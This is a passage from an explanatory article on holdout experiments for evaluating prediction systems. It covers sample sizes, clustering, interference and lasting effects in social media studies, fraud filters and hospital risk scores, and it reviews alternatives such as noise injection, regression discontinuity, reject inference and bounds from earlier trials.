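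Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for the combinations of rates that a given number of cases is too small to tell apart. Suppose a hospital can include at most 1,000 patients per group, and 12% have a complication after a prediction of 0. By the paper's formula, any complication rate between about 9.3% and 15.0% after a prediction of 1 falls in this region. The hospital could easily miss a drop from 12% to 11%, which would mean 10,000 fewer complications among a million patients.

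They also tried the test on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position on the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data for men's clothing, position affected clicks (p = 0.014), but the test detected this effect in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000. The example is a little strained, since an item's position is not really a prediction, but it shows how much data is needed to detect a very weak effect on a rare outcome.

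The test compares averages, so it can miss predictions that help some people and harm others. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that a negative result therefore doesn't prove that predictions have no effect. The test can also be harder to justify than a holdout, because it gives people predictions unrelated to their real risk. Someone at high risk may be worse off with false reassurance than with no prediction.

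### Groups of people and earlier data

If a health service randomises whole hospitals, it needs more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The sample size has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With 100 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The 3,840 patients in each group become about 11,400, or 115 hospitals.

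Adding patients from the same hospitals helps less and less. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the multiplier is almost 21, and the service still needs 81 hospitals in each group. It needs at least about 77, however many patients each hospital has. Larger units can reduce interference between groups, but organisations have to weigh this against the loss of precision. In simulations with data on Airbnb homes, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that randomising clusters of related homes removed up to 62% of the bias but significantly increased variance.

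Data from before the experiment can reduce the number of people needed. Some customers always spend more than others, and a company that knows their earlier spending can subtract much of this variation. The best-known method, CUPED, replaces each customer's outcome Y with

Y − θ(X − X̄)

where X is the same customer's earlier figure, X̄ is its average over all customers, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. Because the company assigned the groups at random, X has the same average in both apart from chance. The adjustment therefore removes noise without removing the effect. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the remaining variance is 1 − r² of the original. A correlation of 0.7 halves the number of people needed, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

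Etsy's *Reducing experiment duration with predicted control variates* reports that improvements to CUPED shortened the company's average experiment by three days. But *Noise Reduction in Holdout Effects*, a master's thesis (Sweerts de Landas, 2023), tested CUPED and several alternatives on large marketing holdouts with very unequal groups, and found none significantly better than a simple difference in means. Many customers in such data buy nothing, and earlier orders may be of little use in predicting who will buy next. CUPED can't help when there are no earlier data, as in Facebook's ad holdout, which people enter on the day they join.

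### How long to run it, and whom to release

Experiments on online platforms typically last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Effects on how often people return can take longer to develop. Experts at their workshop estimated that a change in the ranking of social media content reaches half of its long-term effect on daily use after about a month. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a holdout would capture 88% of it after three months and 98% after six.

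Other effects take longer to appear, or shrink over time. When the music service Pandora changed how many ads it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. At Pinterest, a change to the badges that call users back to the app raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. A half-year holdout also gives the latest launches little time to have an effect. A company can solve this by keeping the holdout for another quarter and giving any further launches to both groups.

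Running an experiment for longer doesn't necessarily make up for a small holdout. At LinkedIn, one week with 10% of users gave a more precise result than two weeks with 5%, because mostly the same users came back in the second week. A longer run helps more in a hospital, where new cases keep arriving. A health service with 43,300 patients a year could detect the fall from 12% to 10% in one year with a 5% holdout, but would need almost five years with a 1% holdout.

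Many holdouts run for a fixed period. Facebook's product teams release their holdout every six months and draw a new one, a practice Statsig recommends so that the same people don't miss out every time. If a company holds out a fresh 5% of customers every six months for ten years, about 64% of long-standing customers will be held out at least once, and time in the holdout will average six months per customer. With a permanent holdout, 5% of customers would be held out for all ten years.

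Only a permanent holdout can show how ten years of the system affects people. Facebook never releases anyone from its ad holdout, and it keeps adding new users to both the holdout and the comparison group, which limits the bias if one group loses more members than the other.

An organisation can also delay its action instead of withholding it. According to Meta's page *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, the company leaves some posts that break its rules online for up to 28 days before acting on them. (An undated copy of the page gives a limit of 7 days.) Meta never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. The time limit reduces the harm, but it also prevents Meta from learning what the same posts would have done over several months.

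### The running costs

The most direct cost is the benefit that people in the holdout go without:

cost = share held out × effect per case × number of cases

If a health service has a million patients a year and the system prevents two complications per hundred patients, a 5% holdout leads to 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 extra complications a year. A holdout of 2,070 patients, which is enough to detect the effect, leads to about 41. The service doesn't know the effect in advance, though, and if the system turns out to be harmful, patients in the holdout avoid that harm.

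The best holdout size falls as the system's effect grows. If the effect doubles, holding out each person sacrifices twice as much benefit, but the organisation needs only a quarter as many people to detect the effect. Keeping the old holdout would therefore sacrifice four times as much benefit as using a new one of the right size. Statsig reports that Instagram began with few ads and chose a large holdout to detect their small effect. When its ad business grew, the holdout became far too expensive, and shrinking it took months of risky code changes.

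Testing on a small share of users doesn't guarantee a low cost. Xu and colleagues consider a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as giving it to everyone for 1.4 days, and the result is too imprecise to detect the drop. Testing it on 50% of users for two days loses as much as giving it to everyone for one day, and does detect the drop.

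Second, engineers have to maintain and test both the old and new code until the holdout ends, when they can delete the old version. *The Case Against Bandit Testing*, an essay that discusses Etsy's testing system, warns that switched-off code stops working over time and that errors affecting few users tend to go unnoticed. Statsig recommends checking the holdout about once a month, because a team that discovers such a fault only at the end has lost half a year of data. Etsy sometimes can't maintain two versions of its underlying code for a whole quarter, so it releases the change to everyone, and the holdout's result then leaves out that change's effect.

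Slow labels add to the wait. If a payments company exempts some customers from its fraud filter for six months and cardholders have about 60 days to dispute a payment, the full result arrives after eight months. Gower-Winter and Krempl mention the same limitation in their own test, where the organisation has to wait for every outcome or analyse only the cases whose outcomes it already knows. Those cases can be misleading because a fraudulent payment may be disputed within days, while an honest one can be confirmed only once the deadline passes without a dispute. Counting only settled cases would overstate fraud at first, and counting every undisputed payment as honest would understate it.

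In a holdout, a company treats similar customers differently. People in the holdout may see friends using a feature that they can't find, or read an advertisement for it. Support staff need a quick way to check whether a customer is in the holdout, or they will waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Facebook doesn't tell users that they are in its ad-free group, but few are likely to contact support because they have seen no ads.

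## When does the untreated group stop showing the world without the system?

A holdout shows how people fare without a system while nearly everyone around them still has it. An organisation may instead want to know what the world would be like if it switched the system off for everybody, or if it had never built it. The answers are the same only if the system affects nobody outside the treated group and has no lasting effect on people who stop using it. Social networks meet neither condition, and much of the evidence comes from them.

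### Traces of earlier exposure

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether removing a system undoes its effects. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

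The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the rows about politics, a positive number means a more conservative position, except in the row on partisanship and polarisation:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 |
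| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison for switching off included 3,759 people and the one for switching on only 1,206. If switching off had reversed the effect, the index would have fallen by about 0.12, which is outside the 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 implied by the reported p-value.

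This is partly because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what participants would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. In that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore still see some of the algorithm's influence.

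The two comparisons involve different kinds of people, however, because users had chosen their original feed themselves. Reweighting the data to match the groups on age, education and similar characteristics did not change the results. But people who actively choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the asymmetry.

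The problem for a holdout created after launch is easy to write down. Let Y(past, present) be a person's outcome, with 1 for having the system and 0 for not having it. The full effect of the system is then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

A late holdout measures only the first bracket. It misses the second, the lasting effect of earlier exposure, because all its members have already used the system. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the language app Duolingo. Long-time users who stopped for a week would keep nearly all their fluency, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. A short withdrawal can even give an estimate with the wrong sign. Smokers who have just quit tend to be irritable and gain weight, so a two-week experiment would make smoking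 appear to improve mood and prevent weight gain.

### The null result at Meta

Lasting effects may help to explain a well-known null result. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the three-month experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Users with a chronological feed saw quite different posts, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The project's two academic leaders did not know why, but suggested that the change might have been too short, that the platforms had been around for a long time, or that people also get information elsewhere (UT Austin, *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms*, 2023).

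The X experiment only partly supports the second suggestion. Even switching the algorithm on had no effect on partisanship or dislike of the other party, so there may have been no earlier effect on polarisation to persist, at least over a few weeks. The views that did change were about current matters, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

The ranked feed also changed during the Meta experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 70% increase in untrustworthy content under the chronological feed means that the ranked feed had about 41% less of it. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by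 about 24% over roughly the same period. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and affected the participants equally, the ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This figure is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently. To measure the effect of its usual system, a company needs a log of every major change it made during the holdout.

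### Holding people out from the start

To keep people who have already been exposed to the system out of the holdout, an organisation can choose the holdout before launch and assign newcomers on the day they join. It then has to plan the holdout before it knows whether the system is important enough to justify one, and keep the old version running for as long as it wants to compare the two.

A company that didn't create a holdout at launch can still hold out new customers, but the group grows slowly. If the company has a million customers, it could immediately put 50,000 of them in a 5% holdout. If it gains 100,000 customers a year, a 5% holdout of new customers would have only 5,000 people after a year. New customers may also respond differently from people who joined long ago.

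A late holdout is still the right design for some decisions, such as whether to remove the system for existing customers. For that, the company needs to know Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), the effect of taking the system away from people who are used to it. Going by X's figures, removing the algorithm would have done little over seven weeks to change the views of people who already used it, whatever effect it had already had on them.

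### A holdout inside a network

Twitter's holdout, the subject of *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, largely avoids the problem of earlier exposure. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users, and it assigned new accounts when they opened. The researchers used this group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. The treated group in the study was four times as large as the holdout, so they calculated

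amplification = reach in the treated group / (4 × reach in the holdout) − 1

Reach is the number of accounts that saw at least one of the tweets. If a party's tweets reached 50,000 accounts in the holdout on some day and 400,000 in a treated group four times as large, the holdout's reach would be scaled up to 200,000, and the amplification would be 400,000/200,000 − 1, or 100%.

In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones. For individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party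 and amplification. This is consistent with the party results because politicians' audiences overlap, so a party's reach is not the sum of its members' reach.

But people in the holdout still followed users who had ranked feeds. If one of those users retweeted a tweet that ranking had shown them, their followers in the holdout could see it too. If these retweets had raised the holdout's reach in the example from 50,000 to 80,000, the measured amplification would be 400,000/320,000 − 1, or 25%, even though ranking had doubled the tweets' reach. The researchers expect such interference to shrink the differences between the groups, so their figures are probably too low.

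The company had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment.

### When the total effect is larger or smaller

A simple model shows which way interference pushes the result. Suppose a person's outcome is

Y = a + bT + cP

Suppose a person's expected outcome is a + bT + cP, where T is 1 if the person has the system and 0 if not, and P is the share of other people who have it. The treated group and the holdout have the same P, so their average outcomes differ by b. Going from a world where nobody has the system to one where everybody has it changes the average outcome by b + c. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the total effect if b and c have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the comparison may overstate the total effect or even give the wrong direction.

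In social media ranking, b and c could easily have the same sign. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, had expected the chronological feed to reduce time on Facebook by only 8%, but the actual drop was about a fifth. He suggests that a loop built up over the months, in which users logged in and posted less, received fewer likes and comments, and so logged in even less. Their friends still had ranked feeds and presumably posted about as much as before. If the friends had also lost ranked feeds and posted less, the drop would probably have been larger.

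Ranking may also change what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which surveyed Twitter users about posts in their feeds, notes that the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture this change. Munger argues that producers' reaction to audience feedback is by far the largest effect of social media. If he is right, most of that effect falls in c, because the treated group and the holdout read the same writers.

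Competition has the opposite effect. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers who together make 10,000 sales a month, and a pricing tool makes a seller's listings 20% more likely to be chosen. If 950 sellers have the tool, they average about 10.1 sales each, while the other 50 average 8.4. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 20%. But the number of buyers hasn't changed, so if every seller had the tool, each would average 10 sales, the same as before the tool existed. A smaller holdout would not help, since the gap would still be 20%.

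A holdout can also show no difference between the groups when the total effect is huge. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing whether surges in demand cause blackouts by creating surges at randomly chosen substations. If only a few substations get a surge, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if many do, the whole grid fails, including the substations without a surge. The two groups look alike in both cases, even though the surges caused the blackout in the second.

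Nobody can measure c with an ordinary holdout, so estimates of the total effect depend heavily on judgement. In a blog post on the Meta experiments, Cunningham notes that their effects on affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own party compared with the other) were all below 0.03 standard deviations. The measure had risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. But the experiments only reduced participants' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, and changed nothing for their friends and family. His rough guess is that social media's total effect is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

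Applying that multiplier to an effect of 0.03 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or up to about half of the rise. Only part of the multiplier is due to interference, because it also accounts for longer and heavier exposure. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, much of the growth was among people who were not online, and other countries did not have a similar increase.

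Finally, people in a holdout can switch to a similar system elsewhere. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that users who lost the ranked feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, which both have their own recommendation algorithms. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if every platform stopped ranking feeds.

### Randomising whole networks or regions

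To measure b + c, an organisation has to hold out people together with those who influence them. Selecting individuals at random almost never does this. If each person has a 50% chance of being in the holdout, the chance that it includes both a person with ten friends and all ten of those friends is (1/2)<sup>11</sup>, or one in 2,048. With a 1% holdout, the chance is practically zero.

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed dividing the network into clusters of closely connected people and assigning whole clusters. If a person and their ten friends belong to only two clusters, the chance that all eleven are in a 50% holdout rises from one in 2,048 under individual assignment to one in four. The analyst counts only people whose surroundings match their own assignment closely enough, and weights each by the inverse of the probability of that match.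 With individual assignment, some of these weights would be enormous, and the variance can grow exponentially with the number of friends. Well-chosen clusters prevent this. The estimate is unbiased only if the analyst has correctly specified whose treatment affects whom.

Large platforms have used this method. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), Meta forms clusters with algorithms that detect communities in the social graph, and LinkedIn found a way to draw a sample five times as large from its network without making the clusters worse. Effects still spread between clusters, because people have friends in several of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no randomised trial on social media that assigned each participant's friends and family to the same group as the participant.

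Randomising clusters of users reduces precision, for the same reason that randomising hospitals requires more patients than randomising individuals. In *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), Facebook researchers therefore prefer to randomise individual users when interference is weak, and they expect that many product changes need no network experiment. To find out whether interference is weak, they run mixed experiments, which assign some users individually and others by cluster and compare the results.

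If a system changes what politicians or large publishers write, even clusters of friends are too small, because people in every cluster read the same politicians and publishers. The natural unit to randomise is then the country, and there are few countries. With three countries in each group, there are only 20 possible assignments. Even if all three countries with the system had worse outcomes than all three without it, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten.

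### Staff who learn from the system

In a hospital, the holdout and the treated group can influence each other through the doctors. A doctor who has seen thousands of risk scores may learn which combinations of symptoms produce high scores and look for them in patients who have no score. A doctor who has come to rely on warnings may instead stop checking for the danger and miss it when no warning appears.

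Suppose 12% of patients would have a complication if the hospital had never had the system, and 10% do with it. If doctors have learned from the scores, the rate in the holdout might be 11%, and the system would appear to prevent one complication per hundred patients when it really prevents two. If they have lost the habit of checking, the rate might be 13%, and the system would appear to prevent three. Hiding the scores for holdout patients solves neither problem, because using the system has already changed how the doctors work.

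A health service can separate these effects by randomising at two levels. It leaves some hospitals without the system altogether, and in the others it holds out a few patients:

| Patients | Complications if doctors learn | Complications if doctors lose the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals without the system | 12% | 12% |
| Holdout in hospitals with the system | 11% | 13% |
| Treated patients | 10% | 10% |

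The difference between the first two rows is the effect that reaches patients through the staff. The same design works for other kinds of interference, with towns or clusters of friends in place of hospitals.

Separate staff for the holdout are expensive, and a small clinic may have only one doctor on duty. Staff who move between hospitals also take habits learned from the system with them. If the service instead gives the holdout its own team within one hospital, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the system or the team, so it needs many teams, assigned at random. It has to assign them before launch, because once every doctor has used the system, only new recruits lack those habits, and they also differ from their colleagues in experience.

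Whether the staff's learning is a problem depends on the purpose of the holdout. A hospital deciding whether to cancel its software contract needs to know how its present doctors would manage without the software, and the ordinary holdout measures this, at least until their habits change again. The ordinary holdout also suits retraining, because the next version of a risk score will go to doctors who have already used the last one. The relevant risk is the risk under their care, even if it differs from the risk before any score existed.

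### People who adapt to the system

Fraudsters, sellers and politicians can change their behaviour towards everyone because of a system that applies to most people. Thieves deterred by a fraud filter, for example, also stay away from customers exempt from it. On a marketplace, sellers write listings to suit the ranking, and buyers in an unranked holdout read the same listings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that measured a 23% increase in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback uncivil tweets received. Users with a chronological feed would have seen those tweets too.

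To measure this kind of adaptation, a company would have to withhold the system from a whole market for long enough that people notice and respond. This is difficult with fraud. If a company switched off its fraud filter in one country, thieves from other countries might move there, and the company would overestimate how much fraud it would have with no filter anywhere. It would also have to accept the losses during the test.

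Thieves may also look for the holdout. Suppose a company exempts 1% of accounts from its filter, and thieves make 10,000 attempts a month. If they choose accounts at random, about 100 attempts fall on exempt accounts. If they learn to recognise exempt accounts and direct a tenth of their attempts there, the number rises to 1,090 (1,000 targeted attempts plus 90 of the other 9,000). The company would multiply by 100 and conclude that it faces 109,000 attempts a month, almost eleven times the true number. Random assignment should make attempts per account roughly equal in the two groups, so comparing those rates would reveal the problem. This comparison can't detect thieves who have been deterred altogether, because they are missing from both groups.

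Keeping the assignment secret is the remedy for probing, but it is hard to combine with other good practice. Support staff need to look up who is in the holdout, and every employee who can do so might leak the list. The company can't ask members for consent without telling them they are in the holdout. Even if the list stays secret, thieves can find exempt accounts by trial and error. If 1% of accounts are exempt, a thief who tests accounts with payments that the filter would normally block finds an exempt one after about 100 attempts on average, and can keep using it if the exemption is permanent.

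Redrawing the holdout every month would limit the damage, but the new members would all have lived with the filter until then, so the company would no longer have a group that was never filtered. Randomising single checkout sessions gives thieves even less to find, but doesn't show how customers behave after months without refusals. A payments company that needs both kinds of evidence could let random sessions skip the filter to measure wrongful blocks, and keep a small group of customers exempt for the long term, with a low limit on each unfiltered payment. It would then learn little about how the filter affects large purchases.

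## Can the same knowledge be had without leaving anyone untreated?

Holdouts cost money and can harm the people in them, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the same things from smaller changes, older experiments or existing records. These methods replace some or all of the randomisation with assumptions, and most answer a narrower question than a holdout.

### Adding noise to predictions

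*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a result is news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features results that look like news, they get more clicks, which raises the next prediction. An engineer who knew about this loop could switch off the featuring on some pages. But in a large system where many models feed one another, nobody knows all the loops, and it may be unclear what the software should do without a prediction.

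Their solution is to add a small random number, ν, to each prediction before the system uses it. Later they check whether the next prediction for the same case depends on ν. Because ν came from a random number generator, a feedback loop is the only thing that could link the two, apart from chance. If the link is linear, its slope is

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

A slope of 0.2 means that raising today's prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.2. The slope's standard error is roughly √(V / (nσ²)), where V is the variance of the next predictions, n is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 50,000 cases, a V of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the standard error is 0.045, so a slope of 0.2 would be easy to detect but one of 0.05 would not. Subtracting the part of the next prediction that can be predicted from today's reduces the standard error, to 0.014 if that part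 accounts for 90% of V.

The method assumes that feedback adds an amount to the next prediction that depends only on the current prediction. Wager and colleagues tested it by planting artificial feedback in the logs of a real search classifier, using rules chosen to break this assumption. They still recovered the approximate shape of the feedback from about 50,000 cases. The test shows that the method can find planted feedback, but not whether the live system had any.

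Adding noise does little harm because it barely changes what the system does, but this also limits what the company can learn. A payment with a score of 99 stays blocked whatever small number the company adds, so noise can't show whether the payment was legitimate. The method also measures only differences, so it would miss feedback that raised every prediction by the same amount. It measures the effect on later predictions, which may be a poor guide to whether customers or patients are better off.

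### Comparing cases on either side of a line

Sometimes an existing rule can replace the noise. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. People whose inquiries fall just inside and just outside the 14 days have similar finances, but those just outside have an extra inquiry counted, which lowers their score by five points on average. Comparing cases on either side of such a cut-off is called *regression discontinuity*.

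The lower score had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier black marks. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in the latter group is self-fulfilling. They also show that a scoring company would want to limit the defaults its scores cause if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else, because those defaults improve a score's result on that metric.

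Many decision systems already have a cut-off. If a hospital refers patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it can compare patients just above that line with patients just below it. Updates to the model or threshold complicate this comparison, because each patient's score then depends partly on what happened to earlier patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating the score that each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold, then comparing treated and untreated patients whose scores are similar across all versions.

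In one simulation with 3,000 patients, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The estimates were less precise when the model changed. In one such run, the estimate was 13.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 22.5), and the true effect was 9.0.

These estimates describe only patients near the threshold. Patients at much higher risk may benefit far more, so a hospital can't use the estimates to work out what would happen if it switched the system off. The method also fails if doctors adjust the inputs to push particular patients over the threshold. In fraud screening, it can't measure wrongful blocks, because payments above the threshold are blocked and so have no outcomes. A payments company could still use it to find out whether customers buy less in the year after a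 block.

### Reconstructing the blocked cases

Tocker's "virtual control group" uses the payments that went through to estimate how many of the blocked ones were fraudulent. An analyst fits a model of fraud to the approved payments and uses it to score the blocked ones. In the version that did best on real data, the analyst matches each blocked payment with the ten approved payments closest in score and takes the share of fraud among the matches as the estimate. This assumes that a blocked payment and an approved one with the same score are equally likely to be fraudulent.

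Tocker tried this on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, by simulating a filter that blocked 100 payments. On average, the estimated share of fraud was 3.3 percentage points from the truth. But the test was rather easy, because the simulated filter was applied to half of the data, which contained about 250 frauds, so at least 150 remained among the approved payments. A good filter would leave far fewer frauds available for matching.

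The method can also understate the uncertainty in its estimates. In simulations where the fraud model had the wrong form, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about three quarters of the time. With ten times as much data, the average error fell from 3.8 points to 3.0, whereas an error due purely to chance would have fallen to about 1.2.

Lenders have the same problem on a larger scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications. Of the loans, 8,644 (16.2%) ended in default. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2.2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 88.6%, if all of them would have.

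*Reject inference* is the practice of guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers can rarely check these guesses, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,967 loans that the lender Monedo approved at random in Spain. Borrowers failed to repay 66% of these loans on time, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo usually accepted 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73–84% of the applicants it rejected would have failed to repay on time.

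They compared nine ways of correcting the training data, partly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. A model trained only on accepted customers had an AUC of 0.798. Treating every rejected applicant as bad reduced it to 0.668, even though most of them probably were bad. The best method, which assigned estimated outcomes to only a selected group of rejected applicants, raised it to 0.817. Across all the measures, only four of the nine methods ranked better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

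Reject inference was more useful for testing models than for training them. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model on accepted customers alone, their estimate of its AUC was off by 0.123. When they also simulated outcomes for the rejected applicants, using the risk scores they already had, the error fell to 0.011. This large improvement may depend on Monedo's approvals having been fully automated, since the records then probably contained nearly everything that had influenced them. The researchers also needed the random loans to find out which corrections helped.

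If loan officers acted on something they didn't record, statisticians need a *shadow variable*, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable one in either of two lending datasets. This is because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable.

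### Reusing one trial for later models

A health service that has run a randomised trial of a warning system may want to update the model without running another. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what the old trial can still show. They make three main assumptions:

- Patients who get no warning do as well as they would without the system.
- A given warning leads to outcomes at least as good if it comes from a better-performing model, because doctors trust it more.
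- Outcomes have known limits, such as 0% and 100% for survival.

Suppose the model in the trial warned doctors about patients with a predicted risk above 30%. The new version performs equally well but warns them about everyone above 20%:

| Predicted risk | Share of patients | Survival with the old model | Survival with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| 20–30% | 10% | 95% | Between 0% and 100% |
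| Above 30% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| All patients | 100% | 96.1% | Between 86.6% and 96.6% |

The trial can't narrow the range in the second row, because no patient in that group received a warning. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Suppose a quarter of the middle group have the disease, and that without a warning 83% of those patients and 99% of the others survive. A warning is correct for the patients with the disease, so at least 83% of them would survive if warned. It is wrong for the others, so at most 99% of them would. The range for all patients narrows to 88.7–96.5%. The new model could still be much worse than the old one, because the assumptions don't limit the harm from a false warning.

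Zhang and colleagues tested their bounds in simulations based on a trial in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. Outcomes ran from 0 to 1, with credit for defendants who appeared in court and a small penalty for requiring bail. In one simulation, a lower threshold raised the share of defendants with a warning from 28% to 80%. The bounds were 0.430 and 0.761, and the true value was 0.726. Chen and Oberst's method gave a range more than twice as wide. For a retrained model that gave 46% of defendants a warning, the bounds were 0.616 and 0.737, and the true value was 0.728.

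The new assumption requires that analysts know the correct prediction for everyone in the trial, and that the predictions don't change what is correct. Both conditions can hold for a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later, but the second fails when a bank's interest rates cause defaults, and the first fails when a filter hides the outcomes of the payments it blocks.

A trial with at least two models allows some checks of the assumption. If it holds, patients who would get the same correct output from both models should do at least as well under the better model. If they do worse, the assumption is wrong, though passing the check doesn't prove it right. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in the original trial.

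### Using ordinary records

Zhang and colleagues can also calculate bounds without a trial, using records from before a system existed. For a model that gave few warnings, the bounds were 0.624 and 0.764, and the true value was 0.696. But this method assumes that past cases are a fair guide to present ones, which becomes less plausible as the records age.

Once a system is in use, a hospital could instead compare patients whose doctors consulted it with patients whose doctors didn't. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* that the records often don't show which doctors consulted it. Nor can this be reliably inferred from the treatment a patient received. A doctor may have consulted the system and ignored its recommendation, or followed it but the patient missed the treatment. Even when the treatment matches the recommendation,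 the doctor might have chosen it without the system.

Knowing how often doctors follow the model on average is not enough either. In one of their examples, a treatment prevents 20 bad outcomes per hundred patients in one group and none in another group of equal size. If doctors follow 90% of the recommendations in the first group and 50% in the second, the average is 70%. Reversing the percentages leaves that average unchanged but leads to four more bad outcomes per hundred patients overall.

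Yang and colleagues define what such a study should compare, but don't say how to estimate it or when the records are good enough. Better logs would help, but if doctors consult the model mainly about difficult patients, difficulty becomes a confounder, as stone size was for the kidney treatments.

### Shifting cases towards the better option

Bandit methods keep randomising but change the odds as results come in. In Thompson sampling, for example, the chance of choosing an option equals the current probability that it is the best. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* describes a similar scheme for insurance claims, meant to stop insurers from learning the wrong signs of fraud.

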